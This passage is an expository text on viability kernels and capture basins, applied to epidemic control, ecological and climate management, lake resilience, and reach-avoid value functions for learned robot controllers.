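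People may also change their behaviour without being told to. *Behavioral-feedback SIR epidemic model* (2025) lets transmission depend on the current values of S and I. If the reproduction number is at most 1 when infections are at the ceiling and everyone else is susceptible, infections that start under the ceiling never exceed it, even without intervention.

But such feedback can also make it a mistake to wait until infections reach the ceiling. *Optimal Control of Behavioral-Feedback SIR Epidemic Model* (2025) proves that waiting is still optimal under an assumption about how transmission responds, and gives a counterexample where the assumption fails. In the counterexample, waiting has a cost of 47.7 when the ceiling is 11% and a higher cost when it is 15.4%. Waiting for the 15.4% ceiling is therefore not optimal, because a government with that ceiling could lower its cost by following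 the policy for 11%.

### What the government has to know

The policy requires the government to know S, I and R exactly, and the least restrictive version leaves no margin for error. Suppose a quarter of the population is immune, few people are infected, and the government lifts all restrictions because it believes R is 2.5. If R is really 3, infections will peak at about 15%. To be safe for every R up to 3, the government would have to wait until about 34% are immune. A planner who can assign probabilities to values of R might instead ask how likely a policy is to succeed.

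Current infection numbers may not be enough to describe the state either. The equations in *Viability and control of a delayed SIR epidemic* (2024) include a delay, so the starting state must specify S and I throughout a preceding interval.

The model also treats I as a continuous quantity that approaches zero but never reaches it. In a real population, the last infected person can recover while most people are still susceptible. Restrictions can then end, but only until somebody brings the disease back.

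*Optimal control of an SIR epidemic through finite-time non-pharmaceutical intervention* (2020) points out that the SIR model assumes recovery gives permanent immunity. If immunity fades, S can rise again and move the state out of C, and the government may have to reimpose restrictions.

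## Managing a natural resource: returning to safety and staying there

Like a government in an epidemic, people who manage a fishery, a forest or the climate need to know whether they can ever stop intervening. *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states* (Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues, 2016) sorts the states of a system by whether management can stop. The framework uses the *default dynamics*, which the system follows when nobody intervenes; the *managed dynamics*, which include every available intervention; and a desirable region, which is the permitted region K.

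The framework takes its names from the metaphor of a boat on a river. Floating with the current represents the default dynamics, and rowing represents management. The desirable stretches of the river are sunny and the others are dark.

### Shelters, glades and lakes

A *shelter* is a region where the boat can float forever without leaving the sun. Kittel, Koch and colleagues rewrite this class and all the others in terms of viability kernels and capture basins in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (2017). Let X be the set of all states and Viab₀(K) the viability kernel under the default dynamics alone. The shelters together make up Viab₀(K), which serves as the target C.

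| Class | What is possible from there | In terms of kernels and basins |
|---|---|---|
| Shelters | staying in K forever without management | C = Viab₀(K) |
| Glades | reaching a shelter without leaving K | Capt(K, C) without C |
| Lakes | staying in K forever by management, or reaching a shelter by leaving K | in Viab(K) and Capt(X, C), but not in Capt(K, C) |
| Backwaters | staying in K forever by management, but never reaching a shelter | in Viab(K), but not in Capt(X, C) |
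| Upstream | reaching a shelter by some route | Capt(X, C) |
| Downstream | reaching a backwater, but not a shelter | Capt(X, Viab(K)) without Capt(X, C) |
| Eddies | entering K again and again, but never staying | two sets, inside and outside K, each in the other's capture basin |
| Abysses | entering K only a limited number of times | the states in no other class |
| Trenches | never entering K again | X without Capt(X, K) |

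The capture basin of the shelters inside the desirable region is therefore the shelters and glades together. In the epidemic, the no-effort zone is a shelter and the rest of its capture basin is a glade.

The upstream contains the shelters, glades and lakes. It also contains dark states, and some sunny states from which the system must leave K for a time whatever the manager does.

In their original definitions, Heitzig and colleagues accept an evolution that only approaches the shelter, and they require that very small disturbances cannot make the shelter unreachable. Kittel and colleagues instead require arrival in finite time, which is easier to compute, and expect the difference to matter little in practice.

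### The dilemma in a lake

In a lake, the manager can keep the system acceptable by constant effort, or can leave the desirable region for a while to reach a place where no effort is necessary. Heitzig and colleagues illustrate this with two kinds of plant that compete for a field. Let x₁ and x₂ be the shares of the field that they cover. Each plant changes the soil to suit itself, and the second grows twice as fast:

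x₁′ = x₁(√(x₁(1 − x₂)) − x₁ − h₁)

x₂′ = 2x₂(√(x₂(1 − x₁)) − x₂) − h₂x₂.

By default, both harvest rates h₁ and h₂ are 0.2. The desirable region requires a total cover above 0.65.

Suppose the first plant dominates and only traces of the second remain. Under default harvesting, the cover settles at 0.52, which is too low. If the farmer cuts both harvest rates to 0.1, the cover settles at 0.79, but the farmer has to keep the rates that low forever.

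The farmer can instead protect the second plant completely and harvest the first at a rate of 0.4. The first plant then dies out, because √x₁ − x₁ is never more than 0.25. The total cover falls below 0.65 while the second plant is spreading. Once the second plant has taken over, the farmer can return to default harvesting. The cover then settles at 0.79, and this state is in a shelter.

Constant management is also risky, because the system drifts out of K if the effort ever fails. Leaving K does definite harm now, and the people harmed may never see the benefit. The classification doesn't rank these two options, and Heitzig and colleagues argue that managers should choose between them before they optimise anything.

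Where the manager can keep the system inside the lake forever, the lake is *time-unlimited*, and the manager can delay the choice indefinitely. From any other lake state, the system must eventually leave the lake, so the choice has a deadline. Kittel and colleagues call this a pressing lake dilemma.

### A model of climate, output and renewable energy

Kittel and colleagues apply the classification to a deliberately simple model of the world economy. Its three variables are A, the carbon in the atmosphere above the pre-industrial level, in gigatonnes (GtC); Y, world economic output in dollars per year; and S, a stock of knowledge about renewable energy, which they measure by past production in gigajoules (GJ). The equations are

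A′ = E − A/50

Y′ = (β − θA)Y

S′ = R − S/50.

E stands for carbon emissions and R for renewable energy production. Each year, natural processes remove a fiftieth of the excess carbon, and a fiftieth of the knowledge becomes useless. Output has a basic growth rate β of 3% a year. Climate damage, with θ = 8.57 × 10⁻⁵, reduces this rate.

The economy needs one gigajoule of energy for every $147 of output. Renewables supply a share S²/(S² + σ²) of this energy, where σ = 4 × 10¹² GJ is the level of knowledge at which they cost the same as fossil fuels. Fossil fuels supply the rest and emit one gigatonne of carbon for every 4.7 × 10¹⁰ GJ.

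The desirable region has an upper limit on carbon, A < 345 GtC, or about 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and a lower limit on output, Y > $40 trillion, roughly the level in 2000. The two management options are a low-growth policy, which halves β to 1.5%, and an energy policy, which halves the relative cost of renewables and so lowers σ to 2.83 × 10¹² GJ.

Without management, the model has two attractors. In one, output and knowledge grow without limit and the excess carbon disappears. The other is a fossil-fuel economy with 350 GtC and an output of $48 trillion, just outside the carbon limit. Permanent low growth moves the second attractor to 175 GtC and $24 trillion, which breaks the output limit instead. A growth rate between the two, such as 2.7%, gives 315 GtC and $44 trillion, which is inside K. A manager can produce this rate by switching rapidly between the two policies. (One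 sentence in the published version denies that any growth rate does this, but the formula there gives the same figures.)

Kittel and colleagues find the regions with Saint-Pierre's algorithm, which removes points from a grid much as we removed states from the eight-state graph. They first compress each unbounded variable into the interval from 0 to 1. They also rescale time so that the state moves at nearly the same speed everywhere. Rescaling time leaves viability kernels and capture basins unchanged because neither depends on how long an evolution takes, though a deadline would need separate treatment.

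The computation finds a shelter, where knowledge is already high enough for renewables to meet growing demand, and a thin glade next to it. It also finds a backwater, where knowledge is too low for the energy policy to make renewables competitive, but restrained growth can keep the economy within both limits forever. If the low-growth option allowed a rate above about 2.95%, only eddies would remain in place of the backwater.

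For the state of the world around 2015, Kittel and colleagues take A = 240 GtC, Y = $70 trillion and S = 5 × 10¹¹ GJ. Without management, carbon passes the limit after about 21 years, and knowledge shrinks because renewables supply only 1.5% of energy. The energy policy makes knowledge grow, but by itself delays passing the carbon limit by only a year or two. Kittel and colleagues place this state in a time-limited lake, where the world can either restrain growth forever or exceed the carbon limit for a time on the way to the shelter.

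The published version, *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms*, includes a warning that this result depends on the resolution of the grid. It also cites *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* (Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues, 2019), which used a learning program and found evidence that the same state is in a glade.

The answer also depends on whether both policies can operate at once. Kittel and colleagues write that policies may be combined in any way, but their formal list of controls allows only one at a time, or rapid switching between them. If both can operate together, solving the equations numerically gives a route to the shelter that never leaves K, so the state is in a glade and there is no dilemma. About 35 years of both policies lower output to about $49 trillion and raise knowledge by a third, while carbon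 stays below 330 GtC. The manager then keeps the energy policy and lets growth recover just enough to hold output steady. After roughly another 75 years, renewables supply half of all energy and carbon is falling.

### Targets that can be held

Every glade lies inside the viability kernel, because the system can remain in a shelter once it arrives. This is a case of a more general theorem. Call C *viable* if, from each of its states, at least one evolution stays in C forever. Kittel and colleagues state that if C is viable and lies inside K, then

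Capt(K, C) ⊂ Viab(K).

The proof joins two evolutions. From any state in Capt(K, C), some evolution stays in K until it reaches C at a time T. Since C is viable, another evolution starts from the point of arrival and stays in C forever. The system can follow the first evolution until T and the second from then on, because the available velocities depend only on the present state. This combined evolution never leaves K, so the starting state belongs to Viab(K).

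The theorem fails if the system cannot stay in the target, and f and g on the eight-state graph are examples. The converse also fails, because from a backwater the system can stay in K forever but cannot reach a shelter.

If we take the viability kernel itself as the target, the theorem gives

Capt(K, Viab(K)) = Viab(K).

So a system in K but outside the viability kernel cannot get back to the kernel without first leaving K.

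Many engineering tasks require a system to reach a target while avoiding obstacles, and then stay there. *Fossil 2.0* (2023), which describes a tool for verifying control systems, distinguishes these from plain reach-while-avoid tasks, which set no condition on what happens after arrival. In a reach-and-stay task, the system may enter and leave the final set several times, as long as it eventually stays in it.

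The states from which such a task is possible form the set Capt(K, Viab(C)). When an evolution enters C for the last time, it stays there forever, so the state at which it enters is in Viab(C). Conversely, if the system can reach Viab(C) without leaving K, it can then stay in C. The designer therefore has to find and aim for the part of the target where the system can stay. In the spring example, the bell's target was 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1, and the only state in it where the motor can hold the weight is at rest at x = 0.5.

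Deadlines are also simpler to handle when the system can stay in the target after reaching it. *Back to Base* (2025) proves that reaching such a target by time T is equivalent to being in it at time T, even with disturbances, because a system that arrives early can wait there. *Steering with Contingencies* (2026) also assumes that the system can stay in any target it reaches, for a system that must keep a minimum number of alternative targets within reach throughout a manoeuvre.

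In some tasks, the system must remain safe forever and also converge to a part of the target where it can stay under the worst disturbance. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) treats this case, in which capture is closely related to attraction. According to *Smooth Converse Lyapunov-Barrier Theorems for Asymptotic Stability with Safety Constraints* (2020), if a system always reaches a target safely and stays there despite disturbances up to some size, it has an asymptotically stable set inside the target for any smaller size of disturbance. Conversely, a system that converges safely to a set also safely reaches and stays in any slightly larger set.

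### Resilience as a way back

A shock can push a well-managed system out of its viability kernel, and the manager then needs to know whether it can return. Ecologists call this capacity *resilience*. The older measure, which goes back to C. S. Holling's work of 1973, uses the basin of attraction. As *Dynamical Diagnosis and Solutions for Resilient Natural and Social Systems* (2012) explains it, an ecosystem recovers from any shock that leaves it in the basin of its equilibrium, so a larger basin means more resilience. (Holling's paper contains no equations, as *A Mathematical Framework for Resilience* (2018) points out, so any formula for the idea is an interpretation.)

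Basin size doesn't measure how quickly the system returns, so *How to find simple nonlocal stability and resilience measures* (2017) proposes measures based on return times. One of them counts only the states from which the system returns within a set number of years.

Martin (2004), in *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience*, objects that a basin of attraction exists only once someone has fixed a rule for the controls. If managers can change that rule, the basin describes the system under only one policy. Martin, Deffuant and Calabrese (2011), in *Defining Resilience Mathematically*, use a model of grazing land to discuss further limits of attractor-based measures.

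Martin instead starts from a property people want to keep, such as clear water, and takes K to be the states that have it. Each evolution has a cost, which is zero if the property is never lost and infinite if it is still missing at the end of the period under study. One simple cost is the *time of crisis*, the total time spent outside K. The resilience of a state is the inverse of the lowest achievable cost after the worst shock the manager anticipates.

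The states from which recovery is possible form another capture basin. Let K′ be a wider region that contains every state people will tolerate during the recovery. Ignoring the time limit, the lowest cost is finite on Capt(K′, Viab(K)). K′ has to be larger than K because a system that starts outside the kernel cannot reach it while staying in K.

### Phosphorus in a lake

Martin applies this definition to a lake that receives phosphorus from farms. Up to a point the lake absorbs it, but beyond that the sediment releases more, and the water turns murky. If P is the phosphorus in the water and L the yearly input, in suitable units,

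P′ = L − bP + P⁸/(1 + P⁸).

The constant b is the rate at which the lake loses phosphorus. The farms need L to be at least 0.1 to make a profit, regulations cap it at 1, and the water is clear if P is at most 0.5. These limits define K. The manager can change L by at most 0.1 a year, and the period under study is 50 years.

When b = 0.8, L = 0.2 and P = 0.25, the lake is at a stable rest point. With L fixed, there is a second stable rest point at P = 1.43, where the water is murky, and the boundary between the two basins of attraction is at P = 1.10. By the older measure, the lake therefore withstands any shock that adds less than 0.85 to P.

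Martin's measure also depends on what the manager can do. If the farms must stay profitable, the time of crisis is shortest when the manager cuts inputs to 0.1 as fast as possible and keeps them there. Solving the equation for three shocks gives the following results.

| P just after the shock | If inputs stay at 0.2 | Under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | returns to 0.25 | water stays clear |
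| 0.75 | returns to 0.25 | murky for about 0.8 years |
| 1.25 | settles at 1.43 | murky for about 6 years |

The older measure treats the first two shocks alike, but only the second makes the water murky. It counts the third as a permanent loss, even though the manager can reverse it. With inputs at 0.1, the murky rest point no longer exists, so this lake recovers from a shock of any size.

A lake with b = 0.4 recovers less easily. With L fixed at 0.2, it has a stable rest point at P = 0.51, whose basin extends to 0.77. The older measure counts a return to this point as a recovery, although the water there is slightly too murky. With inputs at 0.1, the lake recovers only if P is below about 0.87. With no inputs, P must still be below about 0.94. After a shock that raises P to 1.25, the time of crisis is infinite and the resilience is zero.

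The two approaches also give different results before any shock. In the first lake, suppose P is 0.25 but L has risen to 0.5. If inputs stay at that level, P rises to 0.68. A manager who starts cutting them immediately by 0.1 a year can keep the water clear. At this level of phosphorus, the viability kernel includes inputs up to about 0.57, while the set of states that remain acceptable with constant inputs includes them only up to about 0.40. Martin shows that the kernel shrinks towards this smaller set as the manager's power to change inputs goes to zero.

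Martin's model leaves out phosphorus stored in the sediment and treats shocks as isolated events. *Lake eutrophication*, a later study by Chapel, Martin and Deffuant, adds the sediment as a third variable and includes uncertain parameters. To handle random disturbances, *Extending the viability theory framework of resilience to uncertain dynamics* (Rougé, Mathias and Deffuant, 2013) replaces the viability kernel with the states in which the property is very likely to last, and defines resilience as the highest achievable probability of reaching one of those states in time.

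### Who chooses the desirable region

All these results depend on K, which somebody has to choose. If the users of the first lake insisted on P ≤ 0.12, the viability kernel would be empty, because even the farms' minimum input eventually raises P to 0.125. In the field with two plants, lowering the required cover from 0.65 to 0.45 turns the "lake" into a second shelter, although the plants themselves haven't changed. The choice of cost function matters too. When Martin allows the farms to make temporary losses, the best policy cuts inputs below 0.1 for a while, and cuts them further when clear water has more weight relative to farm income.

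Martin accepts this dependence and makes the objective an explicit part of the definition. One can calculate the resilience of clear water, of farm profits, of both together, or even of murky water, which some people who use the lake to absorb waste may prefer. The older measure also requires somebody to decide which attractor counts as healthy and which policy to hold fixed.

When no course of action satisfies everyone, stating K explicitly at least shows which demands conflict. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues, 2023) applies viability theory to decisions about resources that several groups share, using a lake and a neighbouring farm as its example. If a system cannot stay in the desirable region, Heitzig and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with a less ambitious one.

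This is a good defence of the method, but it doesn't determine whose limits to use. It is also easy to hide a failure by lowering the standard until the current policy passes. The limits can leave out things that matter. For example, Kittel and colleagues concede that a minimum for world output doesn't account for how countries and people share it.

In a lake dilemma, the people who choose may not be the ones who bear the burden. *A Thought Experiment on Sustainable Management of the Earth System* (Heitzig, Barfuss and Donges, 2018) presents a related dilemma as a choice that each generation faces in turn. A generation that leaves the desirable region to reach a shelter may not live to get there, while one that relies on constant management commits later generations to the same effort.

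## A robot that learns where it can succeed: reach-avoid value functions

The lake has two state variables and the climate model three, so a grid can cover all their states. Two racing drones have twelve between them, and a grid with 50 points per variable would need about 2 × 10²⁰ points. For such systems, engineers instead train neural networks to recognise the states from which a robot can succeed. A network outputs numbers rather than sets, so they first represent the capture basin as a function.

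### Scoring a run

Let r be a number that is positive when the robot is inside the target and negative when it is outside. Let q be positive inside the permitted region and negative outside. These numbers are often distances, in which case r = −3 means the robot is 3 metres from the target, and q = 0.5 means it is half a metre from the nearest obstacle.

The score of a run is

the maximum, over all arrival times s, of min(r at time s, the lowest q up to time s).

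A robot makes two runs of three steps. In both, r is −3, then −1, then 2, so the robot is inside the target at the last step. In the first run, q is 4, then 1, then 0.5. In the second, q is 4, then −0.2, then 0.5, because the robot clips an obstacle at the second step.

| Step | r | Lowest q so far, first run | Smaller of the two | Lowest q so far, second run | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
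| 0 | −3 | 4 | −3 | 4 | −3 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.2 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The first run scores 0.5 and the second −0.2. The lowest q so far can't rise after the collision, so reaching the target later can't bring the second run's score above −0.2. A score is positive exactly when the run reaches the target without first leaving the permitted region. The size of the score is a margin, which for the first run is the half metre of clearance at the end.

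The *value function* V(x) is the highest score the robot can achieve from state x. Without disturbances, V is positive on the capture basin, except possibly at its edge. Many papers reverse the signs, so a negative value means success.

### Why not add up rewards?

In reinforcement learning, a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. The usual aim is to maximise a sum of rewards, in which each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. In such a sum, a large reward can outweigh the penalty for violating a limit.

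Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching its target and a penalty of 0.1 for hitting an obstacle, with discount factor γ = 0.95. A shortcut hits an obstacle at step 3 and reaches the target at step 5, for a total of about 0.69. A safe detour reaches the target at step 10, for a total of about 0.60, so the robot chooses the shortcut. A penalty of 0.5 would correct this, but not if the detour took 30 steps. If there were no detour, the total of 0.69 would not show that reaching the target without a collision is impossible.

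Kai-Chieh Hsu and colleagues compared the two kinds of objective in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*. They simulated a particle that always moves upwards and can only steer sideways. It had to get past three obstacles to reach a target. Training on the sum gave a reasonable set of successful states only with a well-chosen penalty, and even then the particle often passed close to the obstacles. In a second layout with two thin obstacles, policies trained on the sum could not steer around them from the central region, even when every collision ended the run. Training on the max-min score gave the right outcome almost everywhere.

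Adding up rewards can still work, though. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) expresses the probability of success exactly as a sum of rewards. When nothing is random, the robot gets a reward of 1 on reaching the target, the run ends on arrival or at the first violation, and rewards aren't discounted. The total is then 1 for a success and 0 for anything else.

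This reward is hard to learn from because the robot receives no signal until a run succeeds. With the max-min score, a designer can choose an r that rises as the robot gets closer. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss the missing signal in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*. They also point out that when a designer adds other terms to the reward, such as a penalty for battery use, the designer can no longer tell from the total how likely the robot is to succeed.

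### From one step to the next

The value function satisfies a recursion:

V(x) = min{ q(x), max{ r(x), the highest V among the next states } }.

The inner maximum takes the larger of r(x), the value of stopping here, and the value of going on. The outer minimum caps the result at the current clearance, because the robot can't later undo a current violation.

So V is positive at a permitted state if that state is in the target or has a move to a state where V is positive. This is the equation X = C ∪ (K ∩ Pre(X)) from the eight-state graph, written with numbers in place of sets.

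*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* is the continuous-time version. Suppose the task has a deadline T, so that the value V(x, t) also depends on the present time t. Over a short time h, a robot with velocity f moves from x to x + hf, and its value there is approximately

V + h(∂V/∂t + ∇V · f).

Putting this into the recursion and subtracting V from every term gives

min{ q − V, max{ r − V, ∂V/∂t + H } } = 0.

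H is the fastest rate at which the robot can raise V by moving. The factor h has disappeared because it doesn't affect which terms are positive, negative or zero.

The first term keeps V from exceeding the present clearance q. Where V is below q, the inner maximum must be zero, so either V equals r or ∂V/∂t + H is zero. In the first case, the robot can do no better than its present position. In the second, V stays constant along the best course. At the deadline, the robot has no time left to move, so V is the smaller of q and r.

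For example, suppose a robot can move along a line at a speed of up to 1 towards the target |x| < 1, with no limits on the way. Here r = 1 − |x|, and τ is the time left. If the robot is too far away to reach the centre in time, V = 1 − |x| + τ. V falls at rate 1 as time passes and rises at rate 1 as the robot moves inwards at full speed, so the two changes cancel as required. V is positive where |x| < 1 + τ, which is the capture basin for that deadline.

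A disturbance changes only H, which becomes

H = max over controls of min over disturbances of ∇V · f.

If a disturbance can push the robot at a speed of up to 0.4, the robot's speed toward the target is only 0.6 in the worst case, so V is positive only where |x| < 1 + 0.6τ. The set where V is positive is then the guaranteed set of Margellos and Lygeros rather than the capture basin.

Like Zubov's equation with a limit, this one can have solutions with kinks. States where V is exactly zero are also harder to classify than many papers assume. Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026), in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, give the example of a craft that drifts steadily towards a target consisting of a single point. Its engine can push sideways, but a disturbance can push just as hard. Directly upstream of the target V is zero, and under some earlier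 theorems the controller wins from such a state. But the disturbance can respond to the engine's first sideways push by pushing the same way from then on, so the craft misses. For V > 0 to be exactly the set from which the controller wins, they require an open target, a closed set of forbidden states, and a convex set of velocities available to the disturbance. They add that practitioners need not worry about this for now.

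### What discounting does to the set

Like the set equation, the undiscounted recursion can have more than one solution. On the eight-state graph, let r be 1 at t and −1 elsewhere, and let q be −1 at h and 1 elsewhere. At c, which can move to itself, any V(c) from −1 to 1 satisfies the recursion. The correct value is −1, because the system never reaches t from c within the limits. But a learning program that starts with the guess V(c) = 1 will never correct it.

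Reinforcement learning needs a *contraction*, a recursion that brings any two guesses closer together by at least a fixed factor each time. Repeating it then leads to a single solution from any starting guess. In 2021, Hsu and colleagues obtained a contraction by supposing that the run may end at any step with probability 1 − γ:

V(x) = (1 − γ) min{ q(x), r(x) } + γ min{ q(x), max{ r(x), the highest V among the next states } }.

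This makes the computed set smaller. On the graph, a state that needs n steps to reach t now has the value 2γⁿ − 1, which is positive only if γⁿ is more than one half. With γ = 0.7, state a is no longer in the set, because it needs two steps and 0.7² is 0.49. On a larger graph with the same r and q, the set computed with γ = 0.99 would exclude every state more than 68 steps from the target.

Hsu and colleagues prove that the computed set always lies inside the true one and, under mild conditions, approaches it as γ approaches 1. So if the program solves the recursion exactly, the only possible error is to leave out states from which the robot could succeed. In practice, they started with a low γ and raised it gradually during training.

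A later method avoids the shrinkage. Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, put the discount inside the score, multiplying both r and q at step t by γᵗ. Multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign, so the same runs have positive scores and the set is exact for every γ between 0 and 1. The recursion becomes

V(x) = min{ q(x), max{ r(x), γ × the highest V among the next states } },

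with an extra minimum over disturbances where there are any. This is a contraction, so there is no need to raise γ step by step.

With γ = 0.9, the graph has these values:

| State | t | g | b | f | a | c | d | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | −0.9 | −1 |

V is positive exactly on the capture basin. It is also lower in states that are more steps from the target, so a controller that always moves to the state with the highest value goes from b to t. Under the undiscounted score, t, b and a all have the value 1, so the same controller could loop between b and a.

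State c has the value 0 because the score for waiting there, −0.9ᵗ, approaches zero without reaching it. The states with V ≥ 0 therefore form Viab(K, C), the viability kernel with target. This recursion has only one solution, unlike the set equation, which had two, and we can read both sets from it by using V ≥ 0 for one and V > 0 for the other. The sets differ only in the states where V is exactly 0, which a trained network is unlikely to get right.

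The sign of V is also harder to learn for states far from the target. If γ is 0.9 and r is at most 1, a state 100 steps away has a value of at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, and a network with errors larger than that may get the sign wrong. A γ closer to 1 reduces the problem, but Li and colleagues can guarantee that V has no jumps only when γ is small enough. In their one-dimensional example, the limit is about 0.990.

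In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in continuous time. Their recursion is a contraction whose only solution is the Hamilton–Jacobi value function. The result covers reaching a target or avoiding a forbidden set, but not both at once.

### Staying until a deadline

In a reach-avoid task, the robot must stay within limits until it reaches its target, but some tasks involve only staying. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026) list five standard tasks with a deadline T in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* and point out that none is general enough to include all the others. In particular, "stay in K until T" is not a reach-avoid task.

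To see why, suppose a drone must stay within radio range until noon. To make this a reach-avoid task, we would need a target that exists only at noon. But the theory requires r to vary continuously with time, so if r is positive at noon, it is already positive shortly before. The drone could enter the target a moment early, fly out of range before noon, and still get a positive score.

Hirsch and colleagues solve this by adding a *terminal set*, which counts only at time T. Let ℓ be positive inside it. A run now succeeds if it reaches the target by time T, or if it is in the terminal set at time T, provided that it stays in K until then. Its score in this *generalized reach-avoid task* is the larger of

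- the reach-avoid score
- min(ℓ at time T, the lowest q up to time T).

All five standard tasks are special cases. Setting r to −∞ removes the target, and setting q to +∞ removes the limits.

| Task | What the robot must do | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal set | be in the terminal set at T | r = −∞, q = +∞ |
| Reach | reach the target by T | q = +∞, ℓ ≤ r at T |
| Avoid | stay in K until T | r = −∞, ℓ ≥ q at T |
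| Constrained terminal set | stay in K until T and be in the terminal set then | r = −∞ |
| Reach-avoid | reach the target by T, staying in K until then | ℓ ≤ r at T |

The Hamilton–Jacobi inequality stays the same for all of them, and only the condition at the deadline changes, to V = min{ q, max{ r, ℓ } }.

The generalized task can also combine reaching and staying. If ℓ equals q at the deadline and the task still includes the target, the robot succeeds by reaching the target or by staying in K until T. This is "weak until" with a deadline. For example, if a robot stays outside the target with r = −1 throughout, while q falls from 4 to 1 to 0.5, its reach-avoid score is −1 but its generalized score is 0.5.

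With disturbances, a controller can sometimes guarantee the combined task without being able to guarantee either part, so solving the parts separately can miss states from which it would succeed. In one of Hirsch and colleagues' examples, a system starts at x = −2 and has 4 time units to reach the target, −1 < x < 1, or end in the terminal set, x < 1. The controller can push it right at a speed of up to 1, and the disturbance can push it either way at up to 1. The disturbance can push left to keep the system out of the target, or push right to make it end outside the terminal set, but it can't do both, because the system has to cross the target to get past x = 1. The controller therefore always succeeds at the combined task. The union identity for Viab(K, C) doesn't cover this case because it concerns single evolutions, without a disturbance that can prevent either part.

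The terminal set can also be used to chain tasks. Suppose a warehouse robot A must reach a shelf within 60 seconds, or a slower robot B must reach it within 40. Hirsch and colleagues first compute the value for A's last 20 seconds, then use that value as ℓ in a task for both robots with a 40-second deadline.

In this framework, reach-avoid alone does not unify reaching and staying, even with a deadline. This narrow gap arises because r must be continuous, which rules out a target that exists at a single moment. Viability theory allows closed targets, so we can add a countdown clock to the state, as Aubin and Lesne did for energy wells, and take as the target all states in K with the clock at zero. The states from which the system can stay in K until T then form an ordinary capture basin. Hirsch and colleagues' terminal set serves the same purpose as this target, and they note that their generalized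 score is a limit of ordinary reach-avoid scores.

Unlike reaching a target, staying in K forever has no moment of arrival, and Hirsch and colleagues treat only finite deadlines. If the robot stays in K forever, the discounted values of q are all positive but shrink towards zero. The run's score is the limit of the lowest value so far, so even a perfectly safe run scores 0. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) therefore sets γ to 1 for tasks that only involve avoidance.

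### When success is a matter of chance

A worst-case analysis assumes the most harmful possible series of gusts. If gusts are random, a robot may nearly always succeed from a state where that series would make it fail. The natural measure is then p(x), the probability of reaching the target from state x without leaving K first. It is 1 in the target, 0 outside K, and everywhere else the average of p over the possible next states.

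Suppose the system moves at random on the eight-state graph, with each available move equally likely. From g it always reaches t, so p is 1. From a and b it may go back and forth, but the probability that it does so forever is zero, so p is also 1. From f, p is one half. From c, the system eventually moves to d and then to h, so p is 0.

On this graph, the capture basin is the set where p is above zero. In practice, somebody has to choose a threshold for p. A threshold of 0.4 gives the whole capture basin, and a threshold of 0.9 leaves out f. Even a threshold of 1 keeps a and b, which are not in the absorption basin.

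Pan and colleagues define the set of states from which at least one policy succeeds with probability at least p, and then look for the lowest-cost such policy. Their discounted value is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of success, but the bound is far too low on long tasks. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the robot is certain to arrive after 100 steps, the bound is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. They correct for this by dividing the value by the average discount over successful runs, which gives a better estimate but no longer guarantees a lower bound.

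Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, train a network to estimate the undiscounted reach-avoid probability for a given policy. They must assume that the robot eventually reaches the target or leaves K. Otherwise the recursion again has several solutions, as it would if the system could stay at c forever.

Fontanari and colleagues start from a one-dimensional example by Li and colleagues, in which the state drifts away from zero, the control can push with strength 1, and the target is on the left. If the disturbance has a strength of at most 0.5, the system is certain to reach the target from any permitted state below x = 0.5. Fontanari and colleagues raise the largest possible disturbance to 4 but make it random, with a standard deviation of 1. The set of states from which success is certain then shrinks to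 the target itself, because a worst-case disturbance of strength 4 could always keep the system from reaching it. With the random disturbance, the system still has a high probability of success from a large part of the line.

Their two larger systems each have twelve state variables. In the first, a drone must safely overtake another on the way to a gate. The second is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to cover a distance without falling. Fontanari and colleagues tested both their own network and the method of Li and colleagues on 1,000 states per system, with 4,000 simulated runs from each state. They counted a state as successful if its true probability of success was at least 99%.

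In the drone race, Fontanari and colleagues' network wrongly marked fewer states as successful than Li and colleagues' worst-case method, and it also gave fewer false alarms. On Hopper, the worst-case method missed about 4% more failures in the median run, while the network gave almost no false alarms. The test scores both methods by a probability, which favours a method that estimates probabilities. But a correct worst-case set would contain no failures, so the failures that the worst-case method missed are errors of learning. The network was more accurate but took more computing. It needed over eight hours on Hopper, compared with six minutes for the worst-case method.

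They then used the network as a *shield* for a fast Hopper policy trained without disturbances. A more careful backup policy took over whenever the estimated probability of success at the next step fell below 99%. Hopper had to move forward 6 metres. The table gives the number of successes in 100 attempts, averaged over 11 repetitions.

| Largest disturbance (m/s) | Fast policy alone | With the shield |
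|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 97.1 | 99.1 |
| 0.15 | 90.8 | 97.2 |
| 0.20 | 83.1 | 91.0 |

The shield helped at every level, including 0.20, which is higher than any level in the network's training data. But even at 0.15, the level used in training, the success rate was below the 99% threshold. Fontanari and colleagues believe the fast policy took the robot into states unlike those in the training data, where the estimates were less reliable.

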